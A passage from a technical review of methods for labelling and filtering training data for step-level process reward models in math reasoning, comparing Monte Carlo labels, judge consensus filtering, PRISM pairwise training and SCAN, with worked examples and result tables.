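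| Training data | Steps labelled flawed | Average success rate | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 3.61% | 0.859 | 63.4 |
| Low-score quarter | 12.57% | 0.601 | 64.2 |
| Mixed quarter | 11.02% | 0.716 | 64.7 |
| Full dataset | 3.57% | 0.857 | 65.1 |

Both selections with more flawed steps beat the random quarter, the mixed quarter by 1.3 points and the low-score quarter by only 0.8, even though the low-score quarter has the most flawed steps. These scores alone can't show whether the classifier ranks steps better, because F1 also depends on the decision threshold.

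Li and colleagues attribute this to the labels on the other steps. Many steps in the low-score quarter have only one or two successful continuations out of sixteen and still count as correct. If some of those steps are really flawed, the training data contains similar mistakes under both labels, and the classifier learns less from the extra flawed steps.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The low-score quarter also comes from harder problems and probably contains more solutions in which every step is labelled flawed. The difference between the two selections is only half a point. Many of the doubtful "correct" labels must be right, since stricter cut-offs made the classifier worse. Leaving doubtful steps out of training may be safer than labelling them either way.

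### The Balanced-Information Score

Li and colleagues combine the two criteria in the Balanced-Information Score, which ranks solutions by how mixed their labels are and how reliable the "correct" labels seem. Let $p$ be the share of a solution's steps with the hard label "correct", and let $R$ be the average soft label of those steps. The score is

$$\text{BIS} = \big[\,p(1-p) + \alpha\,\big]\,R,$$

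with $\alpha = 0.05$. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the steps are labelled flawed, and zero when all labels are the same. The constant $\alpha$ keeps unmixed solutions from all scoring zero. If no step is labelled correct, $R$ is set to 1.

For Maya's solution, the continuations from the first three steps succeeded 8, 7 and 2 times out of 8, and those from the last three never succeeded. So $p = 0.5$, $R = (1 + 0.875 + 0.25)/3 \approx 0.71$, and the score is $0.30 \times 0.71 \approx 0.21$. The table compares this score with those of other six-step solutions.

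| Solution | $p$ | $R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's, with step 3 wrongly labelled correct | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Maya's, if no continuation from step 3 had recovered | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Every continuation from every step succeeds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Three steps with 1 success in 8, then three with none | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| A correct solution whose first step has no successes by chance, and whose other steps have 4 in 8 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
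| No continuation from any step succeeds | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The score correctly ranks the second row above the first, because the wrong label on step 3 lowers the first row's $R$. It also ranks the fourth solution last, although that solution's labels are as mixed as Maya's.

The last two rows show that a false "flawed" label makes a solution look more informative, because $R$ measures the reliability of "correct" labels only. The correct solution in the fifth row scores almost twice as high as one with perfect labels. A solution to a problem that is too hard for the completer gets 0.05, the highest score possible for an unmixed solution, even if every step is sound.

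The theoretical case for $p(1-p)$ is also loose. Li and colleagues use it to estimate how uncertain an ideal classifier would be about the steps, because in their gradient analysis uncertain steps carry the most information. But an ideal classifier could be certain that Maya's first two steps are right and her third is wrong, and the labels would still be mixed. The term may work simply because it selects solutions with flawed steps.

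### How a tenth of the data matches the whole

Li and colleagues built each training set by ranking the solutions within each source and keeping the same top fraction from every source. They tested six fractions with two base models, again training for one pass through the data. The figures are overall F1 on VisualProcessBench.

| Share kept | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, by score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by score |
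|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 35% | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

The InternVL classifier performs as well when trained on the best-scoring 10% of solutions as on the full dataset, with a tenth of the training updates. It reaches that performance even earlier, after 50 updates, compared with about 1,100 for a full pass. Qwen needs about a quarter of the data to match its full-dataset performance.

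Single results in this table are noisy. Random selection for Qwen scores 62.0 with 10% of the data but 59.8 with 15%, so a difference of a point or two between two runs means little. The overall pattern is more convincing, because selection by score beats random selection in all twelve comparisons. Its lead is largest when there is little data and shrinks to half a point or a point at 50%.

It is less clear that the score needs both parts. At 25% of the data, the full score gives 65.5, the mixed quarter 64.7, and selection by $R$ alone 62.8, which is worse than choosing at random. Selecting for reliable labels alone is not enough, because the most reliable solutions tend to have few errors. But the full score is hardly better than the mixed quarter when $\alpha$ is 0.02 (64.8) or 0.08 (64.9) instead of 0.05.

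Training on the selected data also helped the classifiers choose solutions. Li and colleagues used the InternVL classifiers to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem in four problem sets. The classifier trained on the best-scoring quarter of the data beat the one trained on all of it on every set, by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points. On one set, accuracy was 41.0% with the selected quarter and 39.0% with all the data.

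### Pairs of steps after the same prefix

PRISM, the training method of Agrawal and colleagues, balances the classes by pairing each correct step with a flawed one. Both steps in a pair follow the same prefix, so the classifier has to compare two ways of continuing one solution. After Maya's first two steps, one continuation might say that the pens cost 36 − 9 = 27 dollars and the other that they cost 25. If the classifier scores the correct step $r^+$ and the flawed step $r^-$, the loss is

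$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-).$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give a loss of 0.67, and so do scores of 0.25 and 0.20. Cross-entropy would push the flawed step's 0.80 strongly towards zero, while the pairwise loss only widens the gap. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this suits reinforcement learning, where differences between scores determine what the model learns. However, because the loss doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are, it doesn't guarantee that flawed steps fall below a fixed threshold. The final scores depend on the original classifier and the details of training.

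Most datasets contain only one continuation after each prefix. PRM800K is an exception because labellers rated several alternatives at some steps, and Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from it. The tree search of Luo and colleagues produces alternatives automatically by generating several continuations from the same point. It also favours attempts that reach a wrong answer from a promising prefix, which should yield errors that are hard to spot. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on a small test set, however, a model trained with the pairwise loss classified 64.2% of steps correctly, barely more than with cross-entropy on hard labels (63.3%) and less than with cross-entropy on soft labels (70.1%).

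Agrawal and colleagues raise the number of pairs to about 220,000 by also pairing steps with later ones from the same solution, which they treat as flawed. They then sort the pairs by the original classifier's margin, $r^+ - r^-$, and train on the largest margins first, so the comparisons become harder as training goes on.

The published counts for each stage include only pairs with margins above 0.1, which total 12,000 of the original pairs and 132,000 of the enlarged set. More than half of the pairs based on human labels therefore seem to have dropped out, including every case in which the classifier preferred the flawed step. Those cases are the clearest examples of the bias that PRISM is meant to correct, but Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from.

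### Are later steps really flawed?

Many of the later steps that PRISM treats as flawed are correct. Suppose a solution calculates the discount in step 2 and the price, 27 dollars, in step 3. PRISM can place step 3 directly after step 1 and treat it as flawed, even though the price is still right and a reader could work out the missing subtraction. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such a step may be correct on its own, but consider it invalid because it comes too early.

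Such a step isn't flawed by the definition used here, so many of these negatives are mislabelled. Monte Carlo labelling would usually label them correct, since a completer that has the right price can easily finish the problem. Other standards are stricter, and omitting an essential argument can invalidate a proof. But skilled people and models often skip routine steps, and a classifier trained on these pairs may learn to reject concise solutions.

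The pairwise loss limits the damage because it only trains the classifier to score the expected next step above the later one, which is often reasonable. Cross-entropy on the same pairs trains it to give a true statement a score of zero, so the comparison between the two losses is less fair than it looks.

PRMBench results by category suggest that the classifier learned mainly about the order of steps. The largest gain was on circular reasoning, where its score rose from 55.0 to 66.0 by the last stage of training. A circular step relies on something the solution has not yet established, much like a step that comes too early. The average for the soundness categories, which include false statements and contradictions, was 71.0 before and after.

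Inserting errors deliberately removes the doubt about whether a negative example is flawed. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses a pairwise loss, but corrupts a step and recalculates the rest of the solution from the corrupted value. This makes the first error certain, although the method also labels all later steps as flawed. However, artificial errors may differ from the ones models make. Agrawal and colleagues avoided them because a classifier might learn to spot superficial traces of the editing.

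### Lower false acceptance or a higher threshold?

Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classifier further in several ways and tested each version on PRMBench. The last column is an estimate, based on the published rates, of how well each version separates correct from flawed steps at any threshold, as in the earlier comparison of classifiers.

| Further training | False acceptance | False rejection | PRMScore | Separation |
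|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 | 1.18 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 | 1.15 |
| The same, ordered by difficulty | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 | 1.19 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs with later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 | 1.11 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, ordered by difficulty | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 | 1.21 |

PRISM reduces false acceptance by about a third but nearly triples false rejection, and its separation is hardly better than the original classifier's. The original's published rates are slightly inconsistent, since 4.3% false rejection doesn't match the 95.4% of correct steps it reportedly accepts. Using 4.3% gives the original a separation of 1.21, the same as PRISM's.

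Successive stages of training also seem to shift the classifier's decision threshold. With ReasonEval-7B, false acceptance fell from 78.8% after the first stage to 61.7% after the fourth, but false rejection rose from 4.2% to 13.6%, and the estimated separation between the two classes fell from 0.93 to 0.80. On ProcessBench, three stages of PRISM raised the Qwen classifier's F1 by 0.6 points on GSM8K but lowered it slightly on MATH and by more than a point on both olympiad sets.

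The plot mentioned earlier, of both error rates across thresholds, is still the best evidence that PRISM does more than this. Agrawal and colleagues also offer a proof that pairwise training lowers false acceptance at any given rate of accepting correct steps. But the proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of flawed steps by the same amount. They support this assumption with a plot that shows only the scores of flawed steps.

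The ablation can't show which part of PRISM matters most. Cross-entropy helps little even with the enlarged data, and the pairwise loss helps much more. Ordering the data made only a tiny difference with 12,000 pairs, and its effect with the enlarged data is unknown because no run combined the pairwise loss with that data in random order.

### Results in search and reinforcement learning

PRISM beat the original classifier at best-of-N selection and guided search in every mathematics and programming setting that Agrawal and colleagues plotted. The mathematics tests use only 100 problems from MATH-500 and one year's problems from the AIME, an American competition. In these tests the scores act as votes for each final answer, so their size matters as well as their order. Subtracting a constant from the original classifier's log-odds might give some of the same benefit, but Agrawal and colleagues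 don't report trying it.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, using each classifier as the reward. The results, in percentages of problems solved, are mixed.

| Test | Original classifier as reward | PRISM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Olympiad | 5.0 | 4.0 |

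Only the gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than chance variation between test problems. The AMC percentages fit a test of 83 problems, so the gain there would be five problems. Agrawal and colleagues give no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether either reward improved it. The scores are low for a model of this size. *StepWiser* reports 44.2% on MATH-500 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so Agrawal and colleagues may have started from the version without instruction tuning, or the training may have gone badly with both rewards.

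## Does keeping only the labels on which two labellers agree help?

Consensus filtering makes "flawed" labels much more reliable, and classifiers trained on the filtered data detected errors better than those trained on Monte Carlo labels alone. But it removes a larger share of flawed steps than of correct ones, which worsens the imbalance. In the main experiment, filtered data worked about as well as unfiltered judge labels with 40% as many solutions. A released classifier trained on filtered data performs far better than the ones in that experiment, but the published experiments don't show how much of its success comes from the filter.

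### The filter step by step

Zhang and colleagues built their training data as follows:

1. Collect about 500,000 problems with known answers, and sample six to eight solutions to each from Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.
2. Split each solution into steps at the blank lines.
3. Run eight continuations from every step, using a Qwen2.5-Math model of the same size as the one that wrote the solution.
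4. Turn the results into hard labels, and delete everything after the first step labelled flawed.
5. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the same solution and name the first error, if it finds one.
6. Keep the solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step, or if neither finds an error.

Maya's solution fails the last test. Two continuations from step 3 reached the correct answer, so the Monte Carlo labels place the first error at step 4, while the judge places it at step 3. The filter discards the whole solution, including two correct steps on which the labellers agree.

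About 40% of 860,000 solutions remained after filtering for agreement between the Monte Carlo and judge labels. On ProcessBench, the classifier trained on these solutions clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels, which scored an average F1 of 46.5. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly differed among the three classifiers.

The filtered set's advantage over Monte Carlo labels is convincing, because it is smaller but trains a better classifier. Its tie with judge labels is harder to interpret. A random 40% of the judge labels might have done just as well, since Li and colleagues lost less than two points of F1 when they trained on a random quarter of their data.

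### The released classifier

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the classifier Zhang and colleagues released, has an average ProcessBench F1 of 73.5, higher than that of the judge that filtered its training data. Each pair below gives the percentage of first errors found and the percentage of error-free solutions passed.

| Source | Judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Released 7B classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8 / 96.9 | 72.0 / 96.4 |
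| MATH | 46.3 / 93.1 | 68.0 / 90.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 / 92.6 | 55.7 / 85.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6 / 90.9 | 55.2 / 83.0 |

The classifier trained on agreed labels is less lenient than the judge, whereas the one trained on judge labels alone was more lenient. Filtering could explain the reversal. When the judge misses an error that no continuation can repair, the two labellers disagree and filtering removes the solution, so the classifier doesn't learn to repeat the mistake.

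But the filter can't explain the whole result. The classifier in the 860,000-solution experiment was also trained on filtered data, and it scored about 27 points below the released model, close to the judge-trained one. Both this classifier and the released model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the paper describes the same judge, hard labels and cross-entropy loss for each. They may differ in the amount of training data, because the researchers also filtered a set of three million solutions down to 1.5 million and don't say which set they used for the release. But *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the released model's training data as about 344,000 samples, which is 40% of 860,000. If that figure is right, the gap must come from something other than the amount of data, such as training settings or the mix of solutions.

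The released classifier also finds flawed steps in solutions that still reach the right answer, although the filter leaves few correctly labelled examples of these errors in its training data. Monte Carlo labels usually miss such errors, so the filter discards the solution if the judge spots the error and keeps it with a wrong label if the judge misses it. The classifier still locates the error in 56.0% of ProcessBench's 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, twice the rate of the classifier trained on human labels. The released classifier has probably learned to recognise these errors from similar ones in solutions with wrong answers. In best-of-8 selection it averages 67.6%, against 66.2% for majority voting.

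### Hard and soft labels

Filtering helped both hard and soft Monte Carlo labels, but it helped hard labels more. In a preliminary trial without a filter, both kinds gave an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2, and best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels. Zhang and colleagues then compared the two on the three million solutions and on the 1.5 million left after filtering. The difference was small before filtering, but afterwards hard labels did much better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8.

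They suggest that heavy noise hid the difference at first, and give two reasons for preferring hard labels. A step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the classifier has to learn. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the chance of success.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because hard labels come from the same eight continuations. A simpler explanation is that the filter checks the hard label but not the soft one. Suppose two of the eight continuations from a correct step on a hard problem succeed. If the judge accepts the step, it confirms the hard label of 1, but the soft label is still 0.25. A correct step on an easy problem might have a soft label of 1. A classifier trained on soft labels therefore still learns how hard the problem is, even after the filter removes most of the wrong hard labels.

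The loss functions differed as well, but if that were the main cause, the gap should also have appeared before filtering.

### The cut-off for a hard label

Zhang and colleagues used the full three million solutions in the cut-off tests mentioned earlier. The any-success rule worked best on both ProcessBench and best-of-8, but they report only the scores and don't explain why.

A strict cut-off is especially harmful when the steps after the first labelled error are deleted. Suppose a solution starts with five correct steps, and the completer succeeds from each with probability 0.6. A rule that requires more than half of eight continuations to succeed labels each step correct 59% of the time. All five steps get the right label in 7% of cases, and in the rest the solution ends at a false error. The any-success rule labels all five correctly more than 99% of the time.

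Comparing a step's success rate with the previous step's may work better than using a fixed cut-off. Zhao and colleagues divide each step's rate by the previous one and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. They then ask QwQ-32B to analyse each step, write and run code to check it, and name the first error. They drop the whole solution if any of its labels disagrees with QwQ-32B's. This removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 examples based on MATH problems.

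The table gives the ProcessBench F1 of their model, which writes out its reasoning before scoring a step, under several labelling rules.

| Rule for a correct step | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | 72.9 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| Ratio of at least 0.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
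| Ratio of at least 1.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 72.3 |

The best ratio beats the any-success rule by two points, mostly because of GSM8K, but loses to it on OlympiadBench. The number of continuations may partly explain the difference from the earlier test. Zhao and colleagues run 32 to 128 per step, depending on the problem's difficulty, rather than eight, which makes the any-success rule much more lenient.

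They didn't test the filter itself, but they trained a version of the model that answers yes or no without written reasoning, so it is effectively a step classifier. It reached an average F1 of 60.0 with the 23,000 filtered examples, against 56.5 for the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on 264,000 human-labelled solutions. The base models differ, so the comparison shows only that a small filtered set can be enough to train a respectable classifier.

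### Agreement on 1,000 steps

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 steps are flawed. Monte Carlo labelling misses 40% of the flawed steps and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. The judge misses 50% and wrongly flags 3%. Suppose also that the two labellers make their errors independently within each class.

Both labellers flag 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 of the flawed steps, and both wrongly flag 900 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1.35 of the correct ones. Both accept 20 flawed steps and about 829 correct ones. They disagree on the remaining 119 steps, which the filter removes.

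| Labels | Steps | "Flawed" labels | Share of all labels | Share of these that are right | Flawed steps labelled "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 57% | 40% |
| Judge | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% | 65% | 50% |
| Agreed | 881 | 31 | 3.6% | 96% | 40% |

Filtering almost eliminates false "flawed" labels, but it also makes "flawed" labels about a third as common as in the Monte Carlo set, because the labellers agree on 92% of correct steps and only half of the flawed ones.

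The last column shows a less obvious limit. Of the 50 flawed steps that survive, 20 have the label "correct", the same 40% as with Monte Carlo labels alone. If the labellers miss shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the flawed steps, the share of surviving flawed steps with the wrong label is

$$\frac{a_1 a_2}{a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)}.$$

When $a_2$ is one half, this equals $a_1$, so adding a judge reduces the share of hidden errors only if the judge catches more than half of the flawed steps. A judge that missed 20% of them would reduce the share from 40% to 14%.

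Given these numbers and the normally distributed evidence used earlier, a classifier with unlimited data and a threshold of 0.5 accepts 80% of flawed steps after training on the Monte Carlo labels and 89% after training on the agreed ones. The agreed labels are cleaner, but they make the classifier more lenient because they are more imbalanced. Training on the judge labels is worse still, because the judge misses half of the flawed steps, which pushes every score to at least 0.5.

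Filtering should therefore be combined with a higher threshold or class weights, and it makes the weights safer. An inverse-frequency weight on the agreed labels would be about 27, and 96% of the "flawed" labels it amplifies would be correct, compared with 57% of the "flawed" Monte Carlo labels.

Filtering whole solutions discards more than filtering individual steps. With the same error rates, a correct six-step solution is kept with all its labels right about 61% of the time. A solution whose only error is in the sixth step is kept with that error correctly located only 20% of the time, because both labellers must accept the five correct steps and then both catch the error.

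Keeping only the labels on which two labellers agree doesn't always worsen imbalance. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* starts with equal numbers of successful and failed solutions to software-testing problems. Monte Carlo labelling marks 55.9% of the steps as correct, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, marks 53.0%. The filter reduces 55,200 solutions to 23,100, and 53.9% of the remaining labels are "correct". Even severe filtering can therefore preserve the balance if the labellers disagree about equally often on both classes.

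The classifier trained on this set also makes balanced errors. It accepts about 25% of flawed steps and rejects about 21% of correct ones, as calculated from its published accuracy, precision and recall on 450 steps with human-checked labels. There is no version trained without the filter or without the balancing to compare it with.

### When both labellers make the same mistake

The 96% figure assumes that the two labellers make mistakes independently. The next table keeps each labeller's error rates fixed but lets their mistakes overlap. In the middle row, both labellers miss the same 30 errors and raise the same nine false flags. In the last row, they share as many mistakes as the rates allow.

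| Overlap | Steps kept | Agreed "flawed" labels | Share of these that are right | Kept flawed steps labelled "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 881 | 31 | 96% | 40% |
| Partial | 916 | 49 | 82% | 43% |
| Greatest possible | 972 | 77 | 65% | 44% |

When the overlap is greatest, the filter keeps exactly the judge's 77 "flawed" labels, including all 27 false ones. The filter keeps more steps as the labels get worse, so a high agreement rate is not evidence of good labels.

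Differences in problem difficulty alone can make the two labellers share more false flags. Suppose neither labeller ever flags a correct step on easy problems, but on hard ones Monte Carlo labelling flags 10% of correct steps and the judge flags 6%. If half of the correct steps come from hard problems, the overall rates are still 5% and 3%. But the labellers now share 2.7 false flags instead of 1.35, even if their errors are independent within the hard problems.

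Related models may also make the same mistakes. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen models wrote the solutions, continued them and judged them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers indirect evidence that different models make better checks. It fine-tuned a model on those of its own solutions whose final answers matched a target. Using the consensus of other models as the target raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 points gained from using the true answers. Using the model's own majority answer raised it by only 1.5 points, which the paper attributes to reinforcing the model's systematic errors. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiment concerns final answers rather than steps.

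The software-testing data suggest that labellers from different model families can still make the same errors. The two labellers agreed on every step in 42% of solutions, which average three steps each, so they probably agreed on about 75% of individual steps. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 85% of the time, and only 3% of the agreed labels would be wrong. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%). Those labels had probably passed the filter. If so, the labellers share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent. The estimate is rough because errors within one solution are also related.

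### A weak and a strong completer

The second labeller can also be another completer. In *Athena*, Wang and colleagues keep only the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. If the strong completer can solve everything the weak one can, this filter drops only the steps from which the strong one succeeds and the weak one fails.

They tested this on solutions to 50 PRM800K problems, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the weak completer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the strong one and eight continuations from each. The weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate, the strong one's 83.4%, and the labels on which they agreed 94.1%. The agreed labels were almost as accurate as they would be if the two completers' errors were fully independent (94.7%). However, these are overall accuracies on data where most steps are correct. In PRM800K as a whole, labelling every step as correct would be at least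 76% accurate. We can therefore infer little from these figures about how many flawed steps either completer catches.

Training on agreed labels brought a modest gain in best-of-8 accuracy.

| Training data | Initial model | MathVista | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random solutions | general model | 73.1 | 45.2 |
| 5,000 filtered solutions | general model | 74.1 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 random solutions | outcome reward model | 73.6 | 45.4 |
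| 5,000 filtered solutions | outcome reward model | 74.8 | 46.2 |

The filter improved results by 0.6 to 1.2 points in all four comparisons. After the researchers also duplicated the flawed solutions, the classifier reached 75.2 and 46.4, nearly the same as one trained on 300,000 solutions with ordinary Monte Carlo labels (75.5 and 46.4). The classifier did better with 10,000 filtered solutions than with the larger set, and its performance continued to rise up to 60,000. None of these tests measures false acceptance.

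### Which errors and problems disappear

Filtering with Monte Carlo labels favours errors that completers can't repair. The filter can keep a flawed step as an error only if all eight continuations from it fail. That happens in 85% of cases if the completer recovers 2% of the time, but in only 10% if it recovers as often as it does from Maya's step 3. Small arithmetic slips are easy to repair, so the filtered data probably contain too few of them.

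Filtering by agreement also discards correct solutions to hard problems because Monte Carlo labelling often flags correct steps. In the earlier example, it marked 43% of the correct steps on hard problems as flawed. At that rate, a solution with five correct steps avoids a false flag only 6% of the time. The filter discards the other 94% even if the judge is perfect, because the judge's correct labels disagree with the false flags.

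On the easy problems in that example, Monte Carlo labelling marked 99.6% of flawed steps as correct. If the judge misses half of the flawed steps, the filter removes almost all of those the judge catches, because the two labels disagree. Almost all the flawed steps that remain are labelled "correct".

Zhang and colleagues don't break down the surviving solutions by difficulty, so the size of these losses in real data is unknown. Their released classifier finds most first errors in solutions to olympiad problems, which suggests that enough useful examples remain.

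### Six labellers and four patterns of agreement

*DC-W2S* keeps some of the disputed labels and examines which ones are useful. Its data are 351,000 solutions, containing 4.2 million steps, to questions about how switching off one gene affects another. Each step gets six labels, three from Qwen3-32B as a judge with different background information in the prompt, and three from Monte Carlo labelling with Qwen3 models of different sizes. The majority decides the training label.

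The method then measures two kinds of consensus. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of a step's labels, which is 1 if all six agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps, where similarity depends on the text and, in some versions, on the genes involved. High and low values of each define four patterns:

- **P1:** the labellers agree on the step and on similar steps.
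- **P2:** they agree on the step but not on similar steps.
- **P3:** they disagree on the step but agree on similar steps.
- **P4:** they disagree on both.

Neighbourhood consensus measures whether the labellers agree with each other on each neighbouring step, not whether similar steps have the same label. The score is perfect even if the labellers unanimously accept ten neighbours and unanimously reject the other ten. But the accompanying proof that a classifier can correct its labels assumes that neighbouring steps share the same true label. That would be doubtful in arithmetic, where "36 − 9 = 27" and "36 − 9 = 25" are almost identical as text.

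The balanced selection described earlier is meant to give the four patterns equal shares. With 100,000 solutions chosen this way, best-of-8 selection reached an F1 of about 64.5% on a type of cell absent from the classifier's training data, compared with 64.0% with all 351,000. A random sample of 100,000 might have scored about as well.

Loss masking is a more direct test because it trains only on the labels from chosen patterns. The table shows F1 on the unfamiliar cell type and accuracy on a separate task that links genetic variants to disease. CellProfiler and ESM are two sources of information about gene similarity.

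| Labels used | Unfamiliar cell type | Disease task, CellProfiler | Disease task, ESM |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 79.0 |
| P2 | 60.6 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| P3 | 57.5 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| P4 | 52.4 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| P1 and P2 | 64.2 | 85.2 | 77.2 |
| P1 and P3 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| P1 and P4 | 64.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |

On the unfamiliar cells, the patterns rank as expected when used alone. P1, with about 62% of the labels, nearly matches the full set. But adding any other pattern to P1 helps by about the same amount, even P4, the least reliable.

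On the disease task with ESM, the order reverses, and P4 alone beats P1 alone by six points. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 290 problems, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but a six-point difference is less likely to be. *DC-W2S* suggests that P4 contains some steps that are hard rather than wrong. If so, strict filtering removes examples that a classifier needs. All of these results measure final answers, not how often the classifier accepts a flawed step.

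### The cost of a second labeller

Monte Carlo labelling usually takes more computation than judging. For an eight-step solution, eight continuations from each step contain about 28 times as much text as the solution itself, while the judge writes one analysis. If filtering keeps 40% of solutions, labelling takes two and a half times as much computation per solution kept. *DC-W2S* generates about 100 million continuations, eight from each of 4.2 million steps with each of three models.

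*Athena*'s small dataset took about 1/45 of the GPU time needed to label 300,000 solutions. The saving comes from labelling fewer solutions, not from the filter, which requires a second set of continuations.

A smaller judge may be good enough in some settings. When *DC-W2S* replaced its Qwen3-32B judge with the 4-billion-parameter version, the classifier's average F1 over all cell types was 68.6%, compared with 68.5% with the larger judge. Majority voting with the Monte Carlo labels may have corrected many of the smaller judge's errors.

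Developers could also run the judge first. If it places the first error at step 5, they could check that label with eight continuations from step 4 and eight from step 5, instead of 64 across the whole solution. A success from step 4 would also show that the right answer could still be reached after each of the first four steps, which would avoid many false flags on hard problems.

A better judge reduces the benefit of filtering. If the judge in the 1,000-step example missed only 10% of flawed steps and wrongly flagged 1% of correct ones, 91% of its "flawed" labels would be right before any filtering. Filtering them with the same Monte Carlo labels would raise that to 99%, but would discard 36 of the 90 flawed steps the judge found.

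## Can wrong labels be repaired or tolerated without a second labeller?

Wrong labels can be partly repaired or tolerated without a second labeller. Classifiers trained on cleaned Monte Carlo labels find more errors than those trained on raw ones. In the two closest comparisons, cleaning raised the average ProcessBench F1 by 8 points and by 27 points. But the larger gain depended partly on a judge, and classifiers from both methods reject roughly 40% to 50% of error-free olympiad solutions. A classifier that corrects its own training labels could also erase the labels that mark the rare flawed steps. The only results that bear directly on this risk show little sign of it, but their data isn't known to be heavily imbalanced.

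### Choosing problems that the completer can solve

Ding and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels are most accurate on problems that the completer usually solves. Their method, SCAN, uses this finding to decide which solutions to label and how. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct is both the generator and the completer for the smaller of their two datasets.

1. Sample 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share that reach the right answer is the completer's self-confidence.
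2. Drop the problems with low self-confidence.
3. Label every step correct in the solutions that reach the right answer.
4. In the other solutions, run eight continuations from each step in turn, and stop at the first step from which none succeeds.
5. Soften the labels just before that step.

Running continuations only for solutions with wrong final answers saves a lot of computation, but it misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Such errors should be less common on the problems that SCAN keeps.

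### Softer labels near the first error

A capable completer can often repair the true first error, so the labels tend to place the error a step or two late. SCAN therefore treats the last two steps before the labelled error as doubtful. Write $c_t$ for the success rate from step $t$, $C$ for the self-confidence, and $e$ for the labelled position of the first error. The label is

$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t / C,\ 1) & \text{if } e - t \le 2, \\ 1 & \text{for earlier steps.} \end{cases}$$

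Step $e$ itself gets 0, because its success rate is zero.

Suppose two of eight continuations succeed from a step just before the labelled error, and the completer solves the whole problem half of the time. The step's success rate is 0.25 and the completer's self-confidence is 0.5, so the corrected label is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by self-confidence is meant to remove the effect of the completer's ability. A valid first step usually leaves the chance of success unchanged, so its corrected label is about 1 even with this completer.

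In Maya's solution, the labelled error is at step 4, so steps 2 and 3 are doubtful. If self-confidence is close to 1, their labels become 0.875 and 0.25. This is a clear improvement for step 3, which contains the faulty subtraction but had a hard label of 1. With a self-confidence of 0.5, however, step 3 would get 0.5, because dividing by self-confidence raises the labels of flawed steps as well as correct ones.

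Dividing a step's score can't fix the label on a correct step from which every continuation fails, because the score is zero and stays zero. SCAN relies on dropping hard problems to avoid those errors.

### What SCAN gained

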